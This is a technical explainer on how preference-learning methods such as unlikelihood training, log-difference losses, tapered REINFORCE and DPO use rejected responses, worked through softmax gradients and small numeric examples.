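# Negative examples in preference learning: unlikelihood terms, DPO's implicit reward and assumptions about bad responses

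## Positive examples, negative examples and the reference model

Preference learning is a stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model using judgments about which responses are better. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and a first round of fine-tuning on demonstrations of good behaviour. A positive example is a response that training should make more likely, and a negative example is one it should make less likely. Developers can fine-tune a model on positive examples alone, but several widely used methods add negative ones. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), includes one in every training pair.

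A positive example identifies a response that should become more probable, while a negative example identifies only one that should become less probable. Which other responses gain the probability it loses depends on the loss function, the data and the initial model. Describing this shift requires notation for probabilities over whole responses.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A response y with L tokens therefore has the probability

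pi(y|x) = p(y_1|x) · p(y_2|x, y_1) · ... · p(y_L|x, y_1, ..., y_(L-1)).

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a distribution pi(y|x) over complete responses. The product of hundreds of token probabilities is tiny, so training uses log pi(y|x), which is the sum of the token log-probabilities. One unlikely token is enough to make the whole response unlikely. If the second token had probability 0.01 instead of 0.8, the response would have probability 0.0045. An objective that lowers pi(y|x) therefore doesn't specify which token should become less likely.

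Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximizes the log-probability of good responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the SFT loss as the average of -log pi(y|x) over a dataset of prompts and high-quality responses. Minimizing this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, and it uses no bad responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains that the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the dataset's response, not from tokens it has generated itself.

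### What happens to the other responses

Raising one response has consequences for all the others, because probabilities sum to one. The gradient shows how. A model's last layer produces a real number, the logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

pi(k) = exp(z_k) / sum over j of exp(z_j).

In a real model the options are tokens. It simplifies matters to treat complete responses as the options, each with a logit of its own. Then log pi(y) equals z_y minus the logarithm of the sum. The derivative of z_y with respect to z_k is 1 if k is the target y and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the logarithm of the sum is exp(z_k) divided by the sum, which is pi(k) again. So

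d log pi(y) / d z_k = 1[k = y] - pi(k),

that is, one for the target and zero for everything else, minus the current probability of each response.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 to four possible answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D. The gradient of log pi(A) with respect to the logits is (0.8, -0.3, -0.4, -0.1). A step of size 1 along it changes the probabilities to about 0.43, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.09. The step was meant only to raise A, but C lost the most probability because its logit fell in proportion to the probability it had. In Ren's description of the gradient as a force, the push on the target is the one that training intends, and the pushes on the other answers come from the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

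Because probabilities must sum to one, raising one response lowers the combined probability of the others. It also lowers each competing logit, but it doesn't always lower each competing probability. If one response has probability 0.98 and two others have 0.01 each, a small step that raises one of the rare responses also raises the other, since nearly all the downward push lands on the dominant response. The update that lowers a bad response, called the negative gradient, uses the same formula with the sign reversed.

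Real models differ from this picture in two ways. First, they have far too many possible responses to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 responses of exactly 20 tokens. Second, the responses do not have independent logits, because the same parameters produce all of them. Ren accounts for this sharing with a factor that measures how similar the model's gradients are for two examples. In his demonstration with handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, but had almost no effect for an image of a 0. Likewise, an update on one response also affects similar responses.

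The simplified model is still useful for identifying mechanisms, though it is a poor guide to the size of their effects. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses preference training in this same softmax setting and notes that several of the phenomena found there also appear when real language models are fine-tuned.

### Preference pairs

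A negative example is most often paired with a positive one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a model that has gone through SFT produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. The better answer is the chosen response, y_w, and the other is the rejected response, y_l. These labels are relative, so a rejected response may be quite good, and the same answer can be chosen in one comparison and rejected in another.

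To get from comparisons to a score, Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeller preferring y_1 to y_2 is

sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)),

where sigma(u) = 1/(1 + exp(-u)) is the logistic function. With rewards of 2 and 1 the first response wins with probability 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give 0.73 as well, since only the difference counts; equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. A developer can fit a separate reward model to the pairs by minimizing -log sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)). If every label in the data favours the same answer of two, no finite difference minimizes this loss, and the fit keeps pulling the two rewards apart.

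The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about labellers, and people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A violate it. Pan and colleagues point out that people who receive a finished preference dataset often cannot check whether the assumption holds. They therefore also describe the data without it, with chosen responses drawn from one distribution, pi_w (the chosen pool), and rejected responses from another, pi_l (the rejected pool). For their analysis, they treat the two draws as independent.

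In practice, the pools of chosen and rejected responses can differ greatly. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, that most popular preference datasets are now synthetic and rated by a strong model. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took the chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, so neither pool was sampled from the model being trained.

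### Reward, and a penalty for drifting

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why maximizing reward alone is a flawed goal for training a policy. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best response, or on the tied best responses if there are several. Better exploration or a reward that captures human preferences perfectly would not change this, because the objective does not reward variety in the distribution.

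The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to a reference model, pi_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Lambert, in *Regularization*, describes it as the strong, general model from the previous training stage. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference, and the policy starts out identical to it.

The tie takes the form of a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q:

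KL(p || q) = sum over y of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and the order matters. If q gives zero to something that p can produce, the divergence is infinite, while the reverse case may cost little. The standard objective for preference training is then to maximize

E[r(x, y)] - beta · KL(pi || pi_ref),

with y drawn from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the distribution on which it was fitted, and the policy should keep its diversity. The parameter beta sets how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference model.

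This objective has an exact solution. Lambert's derivation writes both terms as one average over the policy's responses and divides by beta. What remains, apart from a constant, is the KL divergence between the policy and a certain target distribution, and it vanishes only when the two coincide. The best policy is therefore

pi*(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose, for this one calculation, that the four answers have rewards 1, 0, -1 and 0, and that the reference model gives them 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. With beta = 10 the optimum is about (0.22, 0.31, 0.37, 0.10), hardly a change. With beta = 1 it is (0.50, 0.28, 0.13, 0.09). With beta = 0.1 answer A takes more than 99.9 percent, and the collapse is back. B and D, which have equal rewards, keep their ratio of three to one throughout: where the reward makes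 no distinction, the reference model decides.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This prior describes what the policy should produce, which is separate from the distribution the rejected responses come from. The two distributions are the same when developers sample the rejected responses from the reference model, but they differ in a dataset like Olmo 3's.

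### Four answers and two pools

The four answers serve as a running example, again with invented numbers. The reference model is the model from which training starts. The preference data give one distribution for chosen responses and another for rejected ones.

| Answer | Reference model | Chosen pool | Rejected pool | Optimum of SFT on the chosen pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
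| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the softmax gradient. Averaged over the chosen pool, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit of answer k is pi_w(k) - pi(k), the answer's share of the chosen pool minus its current probability. This gradient is zero for every answer only when the policy matches the chosen pool's distribution. SFT minimizes KL(pi_w || pi), as Korbak and colleagues observe of supervised training in general, and that divergence is zero under the same condition.

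Training may stop well short of the optimum or approach it indirectly. Starting from the reference model, one SFT step of size 1 on the average gradient gives A, B, C and D probabilities of roughly (0.27, 0.34, 0.30, 0.09). B is now the most likely answer, although A is the most likely at the optimum. D's probability never reaches zero, because a softmax with finite logits gives every option some probability, and the gradient on D's logit shrinks as D becomes rare.

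Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the problem of approximating it, and either can go wrong without the other. With negative examples, training can end up far from the target. Others had observed that when DPO on pre-collected responses runs for too long, even the desired responses become less likely, and *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers an explanation. This behaviour does not refute the formula for the loss's optimum, but the formula alone does not predict it.

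The SFT optimum does not depend on the rejected pool, so changing the numbers in that pool's column would leave the last column the same. Yet the rejected pool holds information. Labellers rejected C far more often than they chose it, but SFT still leaves it at 0.1, its share of the chosen responses. B appears in both pools at similar rates. D appears in neither, so the data contain no judgment on it, but SFT still drives it towards zero, whereas a policy held to the reference model might keep it near 0.1. If C should fall below 0.1, the probability removed from C has to go to A, B or the unjudged D. This leaves open what the rejected pool should change.

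## Unlikelihood terms that lower the probability of bad responses

The most direct way to use a rejected response is to add a term to the SFT loss that makes the response less likely. Researchers tried such terms before DPO existed, but for a different problem. Language models of the late 2010s often repeated a word or phrase until the output ended. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed much of this repetition to the maximum-likelihood loss and proposed penalizing particular tokens.

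They trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 50 words of a passage and had it write 100 more, always taking the most probable next word (greedy decoding). About 44 percent of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.6 percent in human text. The model also repeated too much when predicting a single word. Its first choice had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the true next word. Since the true next word is often a repeat, a ban on all repetition would go too far.

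### The penalty and its results

The unlikelihood term needs a set of negative candidates, which are tokens that should become less likely at the current position. Welleck and colleagues used every token from earlier in the text except the true next one. The loss at each position is

-log p(true token) - alpha · (sum over candidates c of log(1 - p(c))),

where alpha sets the weight of the penalty. For a candidate with probability 0.9 the penalty is 2.3 times alpha; at 0.5 it is 0.69 and at 0.01 only 0.01. It reaches zero when the candidate's probability does, and it never goes below zero.

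This token-level version trains on text that people wrote, but the loops occur in text that the model writes. The sequence-level version therefore trains on the model's own continuations. It applies the same -log(1 - p) term to every token in a repeated n-gram, a run of n tokens that already occurred in the continuation. Fine-tuning with it took only 1,500 updates, about half of which used the ordinary token-level loss.

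With greedy decoding, the token-level penalty reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44 to 28 percent, and adding the sequence-level penalty reduced it to 6 percent. With beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and returns the most probable one, the two penalties together reduced the share from 52 to 1.3 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

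Human evaluations were more mixed. Crowdworkers found text from the combined training more natural than the baseline's in 82 percent of 50 comparisons, but they favored text from the token-level penalty alone in only 57 percent of 30, which could be chance. Nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens, also reduces loops and needs no new training. Crowdworkers preferred the combined model to nucleus sampling in 59 percent of comparisons, which was also not a significant difference, while language researchers preferred the combined model in 30 of 36. Human-written continuations still beat the best model's in 64 percent of comparisons.

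In one of their control experiments, they penalized a random 10 percent of the tokens in the model's continuations instead of repeated n-grams. Greedy repetition on the validation set fell from 43 to 25 percent, compared with 13 percent when they penalized actual repeats. More than half of the improvement thus came without any attempt to pick out bad tokens. When they penalized a random 90 percent of tokens, the benefit under greedy decoding disappeared.

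### How tokens outside the loss gain probability

The gradient shows where the removed probability goes. Take one negative candidate with probability p_neg, and write r for p_neg/(1 - p_neg), the odds of the candidate. A training step of size 1 changes the logits by

- 1 - p(true) · (1 - alpha · r) for the true token,
- -(1 + alpha) · p_neg for the negative candidate,
- -p(i) · (1 - alpha · r) for any other token i.

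With alpha = 0, this is the SFT gradient, which lowers the logit of every token except the target. The last line changes sign when alpha · r exceeds 1, which happens when p_neg is above 1/(1 + alpha), or 0.5 at alpha = 1. Above that threshold, the step raises the logits of all tokens that are neither the target nor penalized.

Suppose C has probability 0.7 and A, B and D have 0.1 each, with A as the target, C as the negative candidate and alpha = 1. The logit changes are about 1.13 for A, -1.4 for C and 0.13 for B and D. The step raises B and D to 0.16 each, although the example gives no evidence that either is good. A step on the likelihood term alone would also raise them, because C starts with most of the probability, but only to 0.12.

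Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticize unlikelihood training for this in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. They call tokens like B and D irrelevant and state that the method promotes them, without mentioning a threshold. Their claim holds for the unlikelihood term alone, which always raises the logits of irrelevant tokens. When the two terms are combined, the likelihood term outweighs this effect as long as p_neg is below 1/(1 + alpha).

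Their second objection is that with several candidates, the loss may not suppress all of them. The penalty on one candidate treats the others as irrelevant tokens and raises their logits. Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.8 and 0.05, and alpha = 1. The penalty on the first raises the second's logit by 0.05 · 4 = 0.2, but the second's own penalty and the likelihood term lower it by only 0.05 each, so it rises by 0.1 overall.

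Jiang and colleagues proposed a contrastive loss that depends only on the differences between the true token's logit and the negative candidates' logits, so it leaves all other logits alone. With a single candidate it equals -log sigma(z_true - z_neg), the Bradley-Terry loss with logits in place of rewards. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (2019) and measured how often greedy decoding repeated four-word sequences. The repetition rate was 51 percent with the ordinary loss, 34 percent with token-level unlikelihood, 14 percent with both unlikelihood versions together and 0.8 percent with the contrastive loss. However, perplexity on 50-token passages rose from 26 to 64 with the contrastive loss, while it stayed below 28 with unlikelihood.

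These figures also depend on tuning. Jiang and colleagues had to use a tenth of their usual learning rate for sequence-level unlikelihood, because the model otherwise produced ungrammatical repetitions. Welleck and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned the larger GPT-2 medium with the sequence-level version and lowered the figure from 51 to 4 percent.

### Two losses called unlikelihood

Work on preference learning often uses the name "unlikelihood" for another loss,

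-log pi(y_w) + alpha · log pi(y_l),

which is here called the log-difference loss. It replaces -log(1 - p) with log p. Both expressions fall when the bad response becomes less likely, but -log(1 - p) stops at zero while log p goes to minus infinity. This difference decides whether the loss has an optimum at all.

The original form is easiest to solve with two answers, A and C. Let w_A be A's share of the chosen pool and l_C be C's share of the rejected pool, and let p be the policy's probability of A, so that C has 1 - p. When C is the rejected answer, the penalty is -log(1 - p(C)), which is -log p. With only two answers, lowering C and raising A are the same thing. When A is the rejected answer, the penalty is -log(1 - p). The average loss is therefore

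-(w_A + alpha · l_C) · log p - (1 - w_A + alpha · (1 - l_C)) · log(1 - p).

A loss of the form -a · log p - b · log(1 - p) has its minimum where a/p = b/(1 - p), at p = a/(a + b). Here a + b is 1 + alpha, so

p(A) = (w_A + alpha · l_C)/(1 + alpha).

The optimum is a weighted average of the two shares, w_A and l_C. With w_A = 0.8, l_C = 0.9 and alpha = 1, the optimum is 0.85, above the 0.8 that SFT would give. If C made up only 0.6 of the rejected pool, the optimum would be 0.7, below the SFT value, even though labellers rejected C more often than A.

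For the log-difference loss the number of answers makes no difference. Averaged over both pools it is

-(sum over y of (pi_w(y) - alpha · pi_l(y)) · log pi(y)).

This has the form of the SFT loss, with the coefficients pi_w - alpha · pi_l in place of the chosen pool. If none of the coefficients is negative, the optimum is proportional to them. In the four-answer example with alpha = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.49, 0.37, 0.04 and 0. They sum to 0.9, so the optimum is about (0.544, 0.411, 0.044, 0).

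Rearranging the formula for this optimum gives pi_w = (1 - alpha) · pi + alpha · pi_l. Using the optimum therefore means assuming that a fraction alpha of the chosen pool is actually bad responses drawn from the rejected pool, and pi is the distribution that remains after removing them. C makes up 0.6 of the rejected pool and only 0.1 of the chosen pool, so at most a sixth of the chosen pool can be bad responses drawn this way.

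When alpha is above 1/6, C's coefficient is negative and the loss has no minimum, because training can always lower it by moving C's probability closer to zero. As C's probability nears zero, how A, B and D share the rest has little effect on the loss, provided A and B keep some probability. Their shares depend on the course of training, including the step size and when training stops.

With four answers the original form has no equally simple formula, but its minimum can be computed.

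| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Log-difference, alpha = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Log-difference, alpha = 1 | no minimum | | | |
| Unlikelihood, alpha = 1 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood, alpha = 5 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The bounded loss is also weaker here. Even with ten times the weight, it lowers the probability of C less than the log-difference loss does at alpha = 0.1. A large weight brings back the side effect on irrelevant answers, this time at the optimum itself. A and B both appear in the rejected pool, so the loss penalizes any probability assigned to them, whereas D appears in neither pool and is not penalized. At the optimum, D receives some probability once alpha exceeds about 2.9, and a quarter of the total at alpha = 5.

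The limit of 1/6 is higher than real data would allow. A preference dataset usually has one or a few pairs per prompt, and a response of a hundred tokens rarely occurs twice. Most rejected responses never appear as chosen ones, so their share of the chosen data is zero and their coefficient is negative for every positive alpha. With such data, the log-difference loss has no minimum for any positive alpha.

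When the original unlikelihood term, -log(1 - pi(y_l)), is applied to a whole response, both the term and its gradient are nearly zero from the start, because pi(y_l) is a product of many token probabilities. Researchers therefore apply the term to one token at a time, but this also penalizes the harmless words in a bad response.

### The baseline in the DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a method they call unlikelihood and attribute to Welleck and colleagues, but the loss they describe is the log-difference loss. They ran this method with alpha at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on a task in which GPT-2 large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to measure how positive the continuations were at each amount of divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the best trade-off between positivity and divergence of all the methods compared.

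None of the four weights gives a loss with a minimum. The researchers sampled four continuations for each opening, formed all six pairs, and used the classifier to pick the better continuation in each pair. If the four continuations are distinct, the best is the chosen response three times and the worst is the rejected response three times. The coefficients, from best to worst, are proportional to 3, 2 - alpha, 1 - 2 · alpha and -3 · alpha. The last is negative for every positive alpha, and the third is also negative at alpha = 1.

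Rafailov and colleagues left the unlikelihood baseline out of their summarization and dialogue experiments because its responses were mostly meaningless. Their appendix prints two of its summaries of Reddit posts, which consist almost entirely of the word "when". They attribute this to the unconstrained minimization of likelihood, and the fact that the loss has no minimum supports that explanation. DPO's gradient, by contrast, has a weight that shrinks as the model comes to rank the pair correctly. The unlikelihood baseline did work well enough on film reviews to be included there, so a loss without a minimum doesn't always produce meaningless text. The failure is also weak evidence about the original -log(1 - p), which they did not test.

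### How the pressure changes as a response becomes rare

Comparing the gradients explains the difference in behaviour. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) compares unlikelihood, DPO and a less known loss called ExMATE (exponential maximizing average treatment effect). ExMATE adds to the SFT loss a multiple of the bad response's probability, computed as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If p is the probability of a bad response and alpha is 1, the losses push down its logit in the softmax model by these amounts:

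| Penalty | Push | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p (log-difference) | 1 - p | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| -log(1 - p) (unlikelihood) | p | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| p (ExMATE) | p · (1 - p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The log-difference loss pushes hardest on responses that already have low probability, where there is almost none left to remove. The other two penalties weaken as the response's probability approaches zero.

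Tuan and Wang write that unlikelihood's gradient explodes when the bad token's probability p is close to 1. This is true of the derivative with respect to p, which contains 1/(1 - p), but not of the derivatives with respect to the logits. The derivative for the good token's logit contains that token's probability divided by 1 - p. This ratio cannot exceed 1, because the probabilities of all tokens other than the bad one sum to 1 - p.

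Tuan and Wang's treatment of words shared by good and bad responses is more useful. The sentences "I'm doing great today" and "I'm doing great yesterday" differ only in the last word, so each earlier token is both a good and a bad example. The unlikelihood loss for such a token is -log p - alpha · log(1 - p), which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + alpha). At alpha = 1, training therefore moves the probability of a shared word towards 0.5, however predictable the word is. Tuan and Wang consider this one reason why language breaks easily under unlikelihood training. ExMATE keeps raising shared tokens as long as alpha is at most 1, and it doesn't raise the logits of irrelevant tokens.

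Tuan and Wang tested the losses on two dialogue datasets with T5 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that training with ExMATE before DPO led to an 18 percent higher win rate than training with maximum likelihood before DPO. The models were already old in 2024, so this result supports ExMATE less strongly than the algebra does.

### Bad samples from an older policy

The log-difference loss also appears, in a different form, in REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. REINFORCE samples responses from the policy and changes the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. With a reward of +1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, it raises log pi for the correct answer and lowers it for the wrong one. As long as the samples are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current model, a response that has become rare is seldom sampled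 again, so the method seldom lowers its probability further.

Developers often reuse samples from an earlier version of the model, though, and a wrong answer in such off-policy data stays in the dataset after the current model has stopped producing it. Training therefore keeps lowering its probability at full strength. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on this data, REINFORCE maximizes the average of log pi over the correct samples minus its average over the wrong ones, with each sample weighted by how often the older model produced it. This objective is the log-difference loss with the sign reversed, and it is unbounded for the same reason.

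Le Roux and colleagues use the ordinary SFT update for positive examples. For each negative example, they multiply the update by pi(y)/mu(y), capped at 1, where pi is the model being trained and mu is the model that produced the sample. If pi is a hundred times less likely than mu to give a wrong answer, the update for that answer shrinks to a hundredth of its unweighted size. They prove that this objective is bounded, and that setting any minimum above zero for the ratio would make it unbounded again. Below the cap, the weighted update is proportional to the gradient of the response's probability rather than of its logarithm, so it shrinks as the response becomes less likely, as ExMATE's penalty does.

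The experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 16 sampled solutions for each of 7,473 grade-school maths problems and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions no longer contained a final answer in the required form. DPO stayed stable but ended well below the tapered method. Training on only the correct solutions was also stable, but clearly worse than using both correct and incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions therefore contained useful information that training with the unbounded loss did not use.

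Le Roux and colleagues varied the relative weight of correct and wrong solutions, and accuracy peaked when correct ones made up only 10 to 20 percent of the effective total, both on these problems and on harder competition problems. The cap on the ratio mattered less. The method did just as well without it under default settings, which limit the size of each gradient step. When they loosened that limit and used a dataset with 60 percent wrong solutions, the uncapped version ended with 31 percent bad solutions, compared with 12 percent for the untrained model. The capped version still improved on the untrained model.

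### Rejecting an answer without naming a better one

A bounded penalty keeps training stable but doesn't specify what should replace the bad response. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Current models often answer "Madrid", but a good answer must be a city other than Madrid.

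The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on about 15,000 pairs of plain and negated questions. The unlikelihood run used the original answer as the negative example and had no positive example. SFT trained the model on an answer taken at random from another question of the same type. DPO used such an answer as the chosen response and the original answer as the rejected one. All runs included a term that kept the answers to plain questions unchanged. The results are percentages on held-out questions from the same source.

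| Training | Answer changed | Changed answer of the right kind | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 100 | 91 |
| SFT | 97 | 100 | 8 |
| Unlikelihood | 100 | 54 | 75 |
| DPO | 100 | 43 | 74 |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | 97 | 100 | 87 |

Unlikelihood training almost always removed the original answer, but nearly half of the replacements were not the right kind of answer. This is unsurprising, because the term's gradient raises all other tokens in proportion to their current probability, whether or not they make sense as answers. Results were similar on five other benchmarks, where 58 percent of the changed answers were of the right kind with unlikelihood training and 53 percent with DPO. Average scores on four tests of general ability hardly changed in any of the runs, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

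SFT failed in the opposite way, by giving the same answer too often. Diversity is one minus the share of the most common answer, so SFT's value of 8 percent means that a single answer made up 92 percent of the output within a category. The random targets may explain this, because the model learns nearly the same distribution for every question of a type. If it then outputs its most probable answer, it will give the same one nearly every time.

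The comparison tests particular recipes more than the three losses themselves. Yoon and colleagues describe only one setting for each baseline, with a weight of 0.01 on the unlikelihood term. DPO started from the base model without prior SFT, and its chosen answers were random.

The paper's method specifies what should replace the original answer. It takes the logits that the model computes, before this training, for the plain question and the negated one, and increases the difference between them until another token's logit exceeds the original answer's by a set margin. Training then moves the model towards the whole resulting distribution. The probability taken from "Madrid" goes mostly to answers that were already likely under negation, and these are nearly always cities.

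## DPO's implicit reward and what it does with the rejected response

The log-difference loss sets no limit on how far a rejected response's probability should fall. DPO's loss contains the same two log-probabilities, but Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the regularized objective, which balances reward against distance from the reference model. The derivation determines how hard DPO pushes down a rejected response's probability and when that push weakens.

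### From the regularized objective to a loss

The derivation starts from the best policy under the regularized objective,

pi*(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the partition function, is

Z(x) = sum over y of pi_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta).

Computing pi* from a known reward would mean summing over every possible response to get Z(x), which is out of the question for a language model. Developers therefore used to train a reward model on the preference pairs and then improve the policy against it with reinforcement learning. DPO runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

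r(x, y) = beta · log(pi*(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x)) + beta · log Z(x).

Read this way, the formula gives the reward for which a particular policy is optimal. Z(x) is still there and still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the two copies of beta · log Z(x) cancel:

p(y_w preferred to y_l) = sigma(beta · log(pi*(y_w|x)/pi_ref(y_w|x)) - beta · log(pi*(y_l|x)/pi_ref(y_l|x))).

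The last step is to put the policy in training in place of the unknown pi* and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. The loss for one pair is

-log sigma(beta · log(pi(y_w|x)/pi_ref(y_w|x)) - beta · log(pi(y_l|x)/pi_ref(y_l|x))).

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by beta · log(pi/pi_ref), which is DPO's implicit reward. It is positive if a response is more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling.

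### Which reward the policy represents

Preference pairs cannot fully determine a reward, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no comparison between them. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy, because the added amount cancels when the policy is normalized by Z(x), so it doesn't matter to the policy which of them training finds.

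The implicit reward is always one particular member of its class. Since the policy's probabilities sum to one, it has to satisfy

sum over y of pi_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta) = 1.

Adding an amount f(x) to such a reward multiplies the sum by exp(f(x)/beta), which is 1 only if f(x) is zero, so each class has exactly one member of this kind. In the earlier calculation, for example, the four answers have rewards of 1, 0, -1 and 0, and beta = 1. The sum is 1.09, and the optimal policy is about (0.50, 0.28, 0.13, 0.09). The implicit rewards of that policy are 0.91, -0.09, -1.09 and -0.09. These are the original rewards minus log 1.09, which brings the sum to 1 and leaves A's reward 2 higher than C's.

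The condition covers every possible response, including those that don't appear in any pair. The implicit rewards for a prompt cannot all be positive, and if they fall for every response in the data, they must rise for some response outside it.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every equivalence class contains an implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. They base their claim that DPO loses no generality on this result. But the proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the equivalence between rewards and policies holds for a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each response to each prompt. A policy with fewer parameters can represent only some of the possible rewards. If the labellers' reward is not among them, DPO can only approximate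 it, and the best-fitting approximation depends on which pairs are in the dataset. A separate reward model can also fail to represent the true reward, so the theorem describes an ideal case more than it describes real training.

### The push up, the push down and the weight

Write r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and call r_w - r_l the margin. The derivative of -log sigma(margin) with respect to the margin is -sigma(r_l - r_w). The margin's own gradient contains only the policy's log-probabilities, since the reference model is frozen. Together they give

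gradient of the loss = -beta · sigma(r_l - r_w) · (gradient of log pi(y_w|x) - gradient of log pi(y_l|x)).

A training step moves against this gradient. It pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with equal force, and the factor sigma(r_l - r_w) sets how much force the pair receives. (The appendix of the DPO paper prints this weight with its sign reversed, which would make the push strongest on pairs that are already in order. The paper's main text and Lambert's derivation have it the right way round.)

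At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 1/2. After that, the weight depends on the margin between the two rewards.

| Margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The log-difference loss with alpha = 1 has the same two terms in its gradient, but its weight is 1 for every pair at every stage. The first DPO step on a pair therefore points in the same direction as a step on the log-difference loss, and is beta/2 times as large. The losses diverge only as the margins change, when DPO gives relatively more weight to the pairs that are still out of order. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important, and cite the meaningless text that the constant-weight baseline produced.

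The reference model enters the gradient only through the weight. It determines how far a pair must move before the updates shrink, but it does not pull the policy back towards itself as an explicit KL penalty would. A pair counts as correctly ordered if the chosen response has gained more than the rejected one relative to the reference model, even if the rejected response is still more likely. For example, if A's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.25 while C's falls from 0.4 to 0.35, a pair with A chosen and C rejected is correctly ordered, although the policy is still more likely to write C.

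Beta controls how soon the weight drops as the log-probability gap between the two responses grows. The weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of about 2.9. To reach that margin, the gap must grow by 29 with beta = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, or by 6 with beta = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization. The weight is still not zero at that point, and if a pair always has the same label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The chosen response's probability cannot rise above one, so for any beta, the margin can grow without limit only if the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Unlike the log-difference loss, DPO's loss is bounded below by zero, but this does not keep the rejected response's probability above any positive minimum.

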